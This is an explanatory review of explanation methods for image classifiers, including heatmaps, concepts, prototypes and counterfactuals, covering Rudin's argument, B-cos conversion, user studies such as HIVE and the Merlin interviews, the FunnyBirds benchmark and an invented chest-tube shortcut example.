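Rudin answers that an explanation can leave out so much that it makes no sense. She shows that the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photo of a dog look essentially the same. She also argues that counterfactuals don't help people combine a prediction with facts the model never received. Her first premise therefore seems too strong as stated. A post-hoc explanation can be true, but people can easily infer more from it than anyone has checked.

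**Do high-stakes decisions need explanations that are never wrong?** *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, counts image classification on the internet as low-stakes. The argument about high-stakes decisions therefore applies to diagnosing disease from an X-ray but not to labelling a wren.

A patient might reply that a correct diagnosis matters more than a correct explanation. If a black box misses fewer tumours, its record on past patients could be a better reason to trust it than a calculation the doctor can read. But that record may not carry over to a new hospital. Rudin cites a network for chest X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine. She concedes that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed this fault. Imperfect explanations can therefore be useful in high-stakes work.

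Rudin's case is stronger where someone has to combine a prediction with other information. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the whole model would see this omission and allow for it, but might never learn of it from a post-hoc list of the factors that mattered most.

**Can interpretable models be as accurate?** Rudin's best evidence comes from data in which each entry already means something, such as a person's age or number of previous offences. Three if-then rules predict re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another, and the real gains came from interpreting the results and correcting the data.

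She also gives a general reason to expect this. A limited dataset usually allows many different models that are about equally accurate, and she calls these models the Rashomon set. If the Rashomon set is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand.

One objection is that results from tabular data with meaningful features may not apply to photos, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. An interpretable model could also exist in the Rashomon set without anyone being able to find it. Rudin accepts that deep networks have a major advantage in vision and that interpretable models can be hard to find, but her counterexample is ProtoPNet, which was roughly as accurate as the networks it was based on. Later results partly support her, since newer prototype networks come within about three points of the accuracy of ordinary networks on ImageNet and some B-cos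 networks lose almost no accuracy.

However, this reply uses a looser meaning of "interpretable". The three rules for re-arrest are the entire model, so an explanation that shows them can't be unfaithful. ProtoPNet, by contrast, contains a deep network that nobody can read. For photos, the interpretable models that come close to the accuracy of ordinary classifiers don't remove the problem in Rudin's first premise.

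Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build, and that some high-stakes tasks may require a black box, although she hasn't encountered one. She suggests a rule against using a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule suits image classifiers better, because it requires developers to measure the accuracy gap instead of assuming there is none.

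### What "by design" guarantees

Each by-design model makes part of its prediction transparent and leaves the rest to an ordinary deep network or something equally hard to follow.

| Design | What a person can read exactly | What remains opaque |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck with a linear head | How the concept values produce the class scores | How the photo produces the concept values |
| ProtoPNet | How distances to the prototypes become similarities, and similarities become scores | How the photo produces the patch vectors |
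| BagNet | How the patch votes produce the scores, and which pixels could affect each vote | How a patch produces its vote |
| B-cos network | How much each input value contributes to the score of this photo | How the network arrives at those weights, and how they would change for another photo |

In the invented bottleneck classifier, the margin was 2(0.9) + 1(0.8) − 1.6 = 1.0. By design, this sum is the real calculation, and the photo can affect the label only through the two concept values, so two photos with the same values must get the same label. But the 0.9 may not have come from an eyebrow, and leakage can make the value carry other information.

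When a BagNet gives the eyebrow patch a high vote, no pixel outside the patch influenced that vote, though the model doesn't name what it found there. ProtoPNet's boxes don't guarantee that pixels outside the box had no influence.

Building a model to be interpretable therefore doesn't eliminate the need for post-hoc explanation. It narrows the question from "why Marsh Wren?" to "why 0.9 for the eyebrow?", which someone may still have to investigate with a heatmap or an edited photo. Wan and colleagues observe that research on the backbone, the opaque column of the table, is still at an early stage and mostly concerns the top layers.

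### A new head on an old network

Some methods start with a finished network and make it interpretable. In *Show and Tell*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2025) freeze the backbone and replace the head with a label-free bottleneck that also produces a spatial map for each concept. It uses 370 concepts to classify 200 bird species. They draw a red circle on every training photo at each point of a grid, one point at a time, and use CLIP to score how well each concept matches the circled area. A single layer learns to predict these scores from the backbone's features, and a sparse linear head predicts the class from the average of each map.

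Training involves few new weights, but to prepare the scores, CLIP has to process many circled copies of every photo (49 for a 7 × 7 grid). Benou and Riklin Raviv report that the resulting model can be more accurate than the original network, whereas earlier bottlenecks of this kind lost accuracy. A user can raise or lower a concept's score in one part of the photo and recompute the label.

Whether such a system is post-hoc or by design depends on which head makes the decision. If the new head supplies the label that people act on, the system is a by-design model from the concepts onwards, even though nobody trained its backbone to be interpretable. If the old head still supplies the label and the new one only describes it, the concepts are a post-hoc explanation, and Rudin's warning about 90% agreement applies in full. The name "post-hoc concept bottleneck model" obscures this difference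 because it refers to when developers add the bottleneck, not to which head makes the prediction.

### Retraining a network to explain itself

In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) go further and change the whole network. Some of their changes don't affect its predictions. For example, they convert the first layer to accept six colour values instead of three by halving its weights and giving the three new values the halved weights with the opposite sign. At this stage the network is still the original, so any map of its calculations explains that model, but the maps are still hard to read.

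They then raise B from 1 to 2 and remove the constants. Both steps alter the predictions, so the network needs more training to recover. On a ResNet-18, the score on the photo-grid test rose from 21.4% to 87.6%, but only to 47.2% when they kept the constants.

| Backbone | Original accuracy | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1% | 76.5% |
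| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9% | 77.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 76.3% |
| ViT-B | 75.3% | 75.3% |

Arya and colleagues emphasise that conversion improved accuracy for five of the 12 networks they tried. Some of that gain may come from the extra training. The most accurate original network lost 3.6 points, which is probably a better guide for developers with well-trained networks.

The converted network is a new model that is interpretable by design, and its maps do not explain the original model. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3%, so the original and converted versions must disagree on at least 3.6% of the test photos. The two versions of ViT-B have equal accuracy, but they could still make different mistakes.

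Conversion takes less training than starting again. On average, the converted networks were 5.2 times as fast to reach the accuracy of B-cos networks trained from scratch, but the speedup varied. The ResNet-50 with newer weights needed 10 passes through the training photos instead of 90, the largest plain vision transformer needed 66, and two other large transformers never matched the versions trained from scratch. Arya and colleagues also converted a version of CLIP by training it to reproduce the original's image vectors on a much smaller collection of photos. Its accuracy on new tasks stayed fairly close to the original's.

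Converting a classifier that is already in use into an interpretable one takes more than computing time. A hospital that bought its X-ray software may have neither the weights nor the training images, so it can't convert the model itself. If the vendor converts it, the hospital has to repeat its accuracy tests and reset its alarm thresholds, because the new model will make different mistakes. To tell a patient why the software flagged an X-ray before the conversion, the hospital would have to keep the old model and explain it post hoc.

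## How the forms compare in use

Hospitals and app developers choosing a form of explanation need to know what their users will do with it. Researchers have compared the forms by asking people which they prefer, testing what people can work out from each, and scoring several against known answers. These three methods produce quite different rankings.

### What birdwatchers preferred

Merlin is a phone app that identifies birds from photos and sound recordings, and it has over a million downloads. For *Help Me Help the AI*, Kim, Watkins and colleagues (2023) interviewed 20 Merlin users for about an hour each. The group included beginners and ornithologists, and their knowledge of AI ranged from none to professional.

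Each participant saw three real identifications by the Merlin app: a correct one, a mistake that people would also make, and a mistake that people wouldn't make. In the second, Merlin had labelled a Marsh Wren as a House Wren. For each photo, the researchers showed four forms of explanation, one at a time and in random order: a heatmap, a set of similar training photos, a list of concepts with weights, and boxes that matched parts of the photo to prototypes. The study did not include counterfactuals.

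The researchers had no access to Merlin's model, so they mocked up all of these explanations and told the participants they had done so. The study therefore measures how appealing and useful each form looks to users, but it can't show whether any of them would be faithful to the model or help people identify more birds correctly.

Fourteen of the 20 participants named prototypes as a favourite. They liked seeing the bird broken down into parts, much as birdwatchers describe birds to each other. Participants praised concept lists for the same reason, but seven wanted clearer numbers, and four found concepts such as "long beak" too general. Ten thought the heatmaps were too coarse or uninformative, often saying that they just highlighted the bird. Eight said much the same of the similar photos, which didn't show which features had mattered.

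The heatmap had no connection to Merlin's model, but one participant thought it showed why Merlin had misidentified the Marsh Wren, because the map didn't highlight the features that distinguish wrens, such as the white eyebrow. The model could have used the eyebrow and misjudged it, or relied on something else.

Whether an explanation needs to reflect what the model used depends on what people want from it. Fourteen participants wanted to learn to identify birds themselves. A box around the white eyebrow would teach them something true about Marsh Wrens, even if the model hadn't used it. Seven wanted to know when to trust the app, and an unfaithful explanation could do them harm. Two participants worried that a convincing explanation of a wrong label would make people more likely to believe the label. Others wanted to take photos that the app could identify more easily, and one asked how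 a heatmap would help with that.

The researchers suggest combining prototypes with concepts. Boxes would mark parts of the photo, and tapping a box would show the matching prototype and a short description. Experts and users would help choose the prototypes and leave out uninteresting ones, such as feet. This would probably make the explanations more pleasant to read, but if the model relied on feet, leaving them out of the display would make the explanations less faithful.

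A follow-up, *Interactivity x Explainability* (Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues, 2025), tested whether people would find explanations easier to use if they could interact with them. It used mock-ups of heatmaps, concepts and prototypes, each in four versions. The first was static. The second had a slider to hide less important information, and the third showed labels or locations when the user pointed at something. The fourth let users edit the bird with six menus, each offering two options, and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Twenty-four people, all with academic or research affiliations, tried all 12 mock-ups.

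Participants significantly preferred the pop-up labels to both the static version and the editable birds. Half found the editing overwhelming. The six menus had two options each, which allowed 64 birds, and changing several parts at once made it hard to tell which change had mattered. In 61 of the 72 editing trials, participants made one edit at a time and undid it before making the next.

But the edits also helped six participants work out what the static concept lists meant, which sixteen found confusing. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the four versions. These results concern counterfactuals that users build themselves. A program that found and showed only the smallest change would leave users with far less to sort out.

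### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021), an earlier project also at Princeton University, tested what people could do with explanations from real classifiers. It compared two kinds of heatmap, from Grad-CAM and BagNet, and two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. The project ran 19 studies with 50 participants each, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. (Sunnie Kim led both this project and the Merlin study, while Been Kim led the work on TCAV.)

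In the first task, participants saw a bird photo, a prediction and its explanation, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was correct. The researchers left out the species names so that people would have to rely on the explanation. The last column is the difference between the two columns before it, in percentage points.

| Method | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Difference |
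|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |

Participants believed most of the wrong predictions with every method, so the explanations did little to help them spot mistakes. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes. Participants may also have assumed that classifiers are usually right, which would be a sensible guess if they couldn't judge the explanations.

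It was harder to pass the second task by agreeing with everything. Participants saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct one, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the heatmaps, they also had to say which species they thought the model had predicted.

| Method | Found the correct species (model right) | Found the correct species (model wrong) | Found the model's choice (model right) | Found the model's choice (model wrong) |
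|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 71.2% | 26.4% | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| BagNet | 45.6% | 32.0% | 50.4% | 30.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 54.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 33.8% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

Grad-CAM did best here when the model was right, although it had been nearly useless for judging one prediction at a time, probably because the four maps gave people something to compare. When the model was wrong, participants could identify its choice about half the time but were close to guessing about the correct species. A fairly faithful explanation of a wrong prediction should have this effect, because it shows the evidence for the model's answer, and someone who uses it to identify the bird will tend to repeat the model's mistake.

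The BagNet results show that an exact explanation can be hard to read. Participants could identify a BagNet's choice by picking the reddest of four maps, but they succeeded only 50.4% of the time when the model was right. The maps for similar species apparently looked too much alike.

When participants rated how similar pairs of image patches looked, their ratings had little relation to the prototype networks' own similarity scores for the same pairs. For ProtoTree the correlation was only 0.06, and for ProtoPNet the researchers found no significant relationship either.

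*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE separated the prototypes by class and hid their similarity scores, whereas the networks use the scores to make the prediction. It also argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable. The objection about hidden scores seems fair, since ProtoPNet always returns a best match, however poor. But Kim and colleagues had removed technical details after a trial with a few people, and a fuller explanation could easily have been harder to follow. They had to cut ProtoTree's explanation from as many as ten decisions to the last two.

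In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) expected people to predict a model's output better if the model located its prototypes more precisely and showed several patches for each. The ProtoConcepts user study supports showing several patches.

Kim and colleagues also found almost no correlation between Grad-CAM's localisation scores, including the pointing game, and participants' confidence in the predictions. How well a heatmap overlaps with the bird would therefore be a poor guide to whether it helps users.

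Even so, participants wanted explanations. The researchers asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. The average was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk tasks such as identifying birds and 10.9 for high-risk ones such as driving. Newer prototype networks lose at most about three points of accuracy on ImageNet, well below what participants said they would give up. But the answers show only how much participants valued having an explanation, and many of them had just believed explanations for wrong predictions.

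### How many concepts a person can check

HIVE did not include concepts. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues adapted HIVE's design to test them in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. They divided 125 participants into four groups. Three worked with lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and the fourth saw ten example photos for each class.

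Participants in the concept groups marked each concept as present or absent in a photo. Software added up the weights of the concepts marked present and showed the resulting scores for four classes, and the participant then guessed which class the model had predicted. For these groups, accuracy in the table is how often the highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction. The researchers used only photos for which correct marks would give the right answer, so every error counted here came from incorrect marks.

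| Explanation | Median time per photo | Present concepts that people marked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photos | 11.6 seconds | not applicable | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people took more time and missed more of the concepts, but their accuracy hardly changed. The extra concepts may have made up for the extra mistakes. People were quickest with example photos and almost as accurate. The 4.8-point gap in accuracy between example photos and 8 concepts could easily be chance, because each group had about 31 people and individuals differed widely.

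The researchers recommend using no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what participants preferred. When participants chose between lists of different lengths, knowing how often each matched the model, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 concepts and only 6% chose 64. The researchers did not test whether people did worse with 64. Still, the first bottleneck for birds had 112 concepts, and people are unlikely to check them all for every photo.

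A short list also has to contain the right concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the same scene classifier with two collections of labelled photos, ADE20K and Pascal. With ADE20K, the main concepts for a hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard". With Pascal, they were "plaything" and "road". The difference came entirely from the photos and their labels. The researchers recommend choosing photos that resemble those the model was trained on.

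They also found that concepts were often harder for a network to recognise than the classes they were supposed to explain. For example, their explanation of "bathroom" used "toilet", "shower" and "bathtub", but a simple classifier recognised each of these less reliably than the model recognised bathrooms. It therefore seems unlikely that the model first identified the shower and then deduced the bathroom. The comparison slightly favoured the scene model, which was trained for its own task, while the concepts got only a linear classifier on another network's features. But using features from a scene network instead made no significant difference, so this probably doesn't explain the result.

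### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests automatically whether an explanation matches what a network computes, which people can't see directly. Its images show 50 species of cartoon bird, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. The network trains on 50,000 images, and the test uses another 500.

Software can remove a bird's tail and redraw the scene without leaving a grey block or a smudge. Half of the training images also have parts removed at random, so the network has already seen birds without tails. Together, these avoid much of the usual trouble with deletion tests. The drop in the species' score after a part is removed is that part's true effect, at least when the other parts stay in place.

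To compare different forms, Hesse and colleagues convert each explanation into a list of numbers, one for the importance of each part. For a heatmap, they add up the values over the part. For a prototype, they multiply its similarity by its weight in the class score and assign the result to everything inside its box. They then grade the list in three ways:

- **Completeness** checks whether the parts marked as important are enough to keep the label and whether removing them changes it. Marking unimportant parts lowers the score.
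- **Correctness** compares the order of importance in the explanation with the order of the true effects. If ρ is the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, the score is (1 + ρ)/2.
- **Contrastivity** checks whether explanations for two other species highlight the parts that each of them shares with the bird.

Suppose removing the tail lowers the classifier's score most, followed by the beak, wings, eyes and feet. An explanation that ranks the parts in the same order gets 1 for correctness, one that ranks them in reverse gets 0, and a random ranking gets 0.5 on average. A random explanation would also get about 0.5 for contrastivity.

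The full test covers 24 combinations of network and method. Here are eight of them:

| Method and network | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Relevance propagation, vision transformer | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| B-cos network | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
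| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RISE, ResNet-50 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |

BagNet came first of these eight and ProtoPNet last. However, HIVE's participants had trouble reading BagNet's maps, while 14 of the 20 Merlin users liked mock-ups of the kind of explanation ProtoPNet gives. ProtoPNet's correctness score of 0.24 corresponds to a rank correlation of −0.52, so the parts it seemed to rate highly tended to matter less.

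The conversion method probably accounts for some of this. It turns a prototype explanation into a heatmap made of boxes, so a large box credits every part inside it. It also leaves out the stored example, which distinguishes a prototype from a heatmap. Hesse and colleagues therefore warn that comparisons between forms need caution.

Scores also depended on the network. Grad-CAM averaged 0.86 on VGG-16 and 0.69 on ResNet-50, a larger gap than those between many of the methods. Correctness was the weakest score overall, so a method that finds the important parts may still rank them in the wrong order. LIME's averages were low, at about 0.3, partly because they include zeros for two scores that the researchers had not defined for it.

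In a separate test of ProtoPNet's matches, only 51% of 1,000 patches from test images shared a bird part with their prototype, and 26.3% contained no bird part. The researchers also examined Goyal and colleagues' patch-swapping counterfactuals. Even when two birds had the same pose and differed in only one part, an average of 1.65 swaps per pair involved patches with no part in common.

These two tests don't measure prototypes and counterfactuals on a common scale, and the original study did not score concept models. ConEx later came first on this benchmark, but it combines concepts with a heatmap, so its result is weak evidence of how well concepts work alone.

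More recent work uses the cartoon birds to improve explanations as well as rank them. Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpretability*, address PIP-Net prototypes that mix several features, such as a head and a wing. They define a prototype's purity as 1/k, where k is the number of different combinations of bird parts among the ten patches that activate it most strongly.

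Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, lets a user sort some of a prototype's patches into two groups. It then copies the prototype's channel and trains one copy on each group. They report more consistent prototypes without a loss of accuracy, both on the cartoon birds and on real photos. Because splitting a prototype changes the network itself, the network uses the new prototypes to classify. Hiding a confusing prototype from users would leave the network's calculation unchanged.

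### A chest tube mistaken for disease

A collapsed lung has air between it and the chest wall, and doctors often drain the air through a tube. If most of the collapsed lungs in a training set have already been treated, a classifier can learn to detect the tube. Suppose one gives these margins for "collapsed lung" over "healthy", with a positive margin raising an alarm (the numbers are invented):

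| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Healthy lung | 1.7 | −0.8 |

The chest tube raises the margin by 2.5, while the collapsed lung raises it by only 0.3. The classifier would seem accurate at a hospital where nearly all the test images of collapsed lungs also show a tube, but it would miss untreated patients, who most need to be identified.

**Heatmap.** A good map of the margin would show a bright line along the tube, which would give a radiologist reason to be suspicious. But the tube usually ends in the same space as the trapped air, and on a 7 × 7 grid both could fall in one cell. The map would then seem to mark the disease, and might count as a hit in the pointing game. Reliance on tubes could be one reason maps for this condition barely overlapped the marked area in Cedro and Chlebus's tests.

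**Concepts.** If "tube" is on the list and the bottleneck has a linear head, a reader can see the fault in the head's weights before looking at any patient. This is the clearest warning any of the forms could give. If "tube" is missing, the information can leak into another concept. For example, the value of "visible lung edge" might be 0.9 with a tube and 0.4 without one, for the same edge. A doctor who looks at the treated patient will see a lung edge and agree with the 0.9. She is more likely to notice the problem in a healthy patient with a tube, where the value is high but there is no edge.

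TCAV would also miss the tube unless someone thought to test for it. Methods that find concepts automatically, such as ACE, could help, but a person would still have to recognise a group of thin, pale lines as tubes.

A prototype network might show a piece of chest tube from the X-ray beside a similar piece from a training image. If the box marking each piece were small enough, doctors would see at once that the network had matched the tubes. If the box also contained the edge of the lung, they could assume that the network had matched the edge. Showing the most similar whole X-rays would be an even less clear explanation, because they would probably contain both a tube and a collapsed lung.

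To check a prototype, a researcher can paint over the part of the image it matched and run the network again. Nauta and Seifert point out that a feature may appear more than once in an image. A car-tyre prototype will still match if only one of four tyres is hidden. Similarly, if the researcher covers only the boxed piece of tube, the rest of the tube could keep the match high, and the researcher might conclude that the tube didn't matter.

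**Counterfactual.** Removing only the tube would lower the margin from 2.0 to −0.5 and cancel the alarm, which is direct evidence that the classifier relies on the tube and is easy for a doctor to understand. But few of these X-rays show a collapsed lung without a tube, so an image generator trained on them may also re-expand the lung when it removes the tube. It would then look as if the classifier had responded to the disease. Undoing each change separately would show which one cancelled the alarm. The margin would be −0.5 with the lung collapsed again and no tube, but 1.7 with the tube restored and the lung healthy.

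Researchers have tested how well explanations reveal cues like this, mostly by planting the cue themselves. In an experiment described by Nauta and Seifert, Gautam and colleagues added a yellow square to images and checked whether the prototypes showed it. Adebayo and colleagues planted backgrounds behind birds and dogs, and heatmaps correctly marked them. These results show that an explanation can display a cue to someone who knows what to look for. A yellow square is also much easier to recognise than a tube lying across a diseased lung.

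Finding a cue that nobody suspects is harder. In a 2022 paper cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues, Adebayo and three co-authors warned that post-hoc explanations may be ineffective for this. HIVE's results are consistent with that warning, since participants believed about 60% of the wrong predictions when they saw explanations for them. But they weren't experts, and they weren't looking for a particular fault. The experts who graded heatmaps from an X-ray triage system did notice many that highlighted medical hardware instead of disease.

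Once someone suspects that the classifier relies on the tube, the quickest test may be to fill in the table of margins with real X-rays. This requires each test image to be labelled for whether it shows a tube, but it doesn't require an explanation method. Explanations are useful for raising the suspicion in the first place. It helps to examine them for many cases, including the classifier's mistakes and patients with unusual combinations, such as a healthy lung and a tube.

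### What each form costs

The forms make different demands on developers and readers, and these demands vary within each form depending on whether the explanation is post-hoc or built into the model.

| | Heatmap | Concepts | Prototypes | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Outputs are enough for RISE and LIME; Grad-CAM needs gradients and feature maps | Inner values, plus gradients for TCAV | Feature vectors | Gradients for most searches; outputs are enough if software tries edits one by one |
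| Retraining | None for post-hoc maps; needed for BagNets and B-cos networks | None for TCAV; at least a new head for a bottleneck | None for nearest photos; at least new final layers for a prototype network | None for the classifier, but some methods train an image generator or a smoother copy of the classifier |
| Labels | None beyond the classes | Example images for each concept, or concept labels for the training photos, which software can supply less reliably | None beyond the classes | Usually none beyond the classes |
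| Computing cost | From one forward and one backward pass (gradient map) to 8,000 runs (RISE) per photo | One run per photo for a bottleneck; TCAV repeats the training of its concept vector, typically 500 times | About one run per photo for a prototype network | Often many generator steps, about 1,800 per image for DiME |
| Accuracy cost | None for post-hoc maps; from almost nothing to about 10 points for B-cos networks | None for TCAV; from nothing to over 6 points in the first bottlenecks, and more with short lists | None for nearest photos; about 0.6 to 3 points for recent networks on ImageNet | None, because the classifier stays the same |
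| Effort for the reader | Quick to look at, but hard to compare between similar classes | About 17 seconds to check 8 concepts and 46 seconds to check 32 | Several pairs to compare; HIVE's ProtoPNet sessions took about twice as long as its Grad-CAM ones | Low for one clear edit; high when users have to try many edits themselves |
| Typical way of misleading | The right region lights up for the wrong reason | A concept's value carries something other than its name | The reader sees a different similarity from the one the network used | The generator changes things that the classifier did not need changed |
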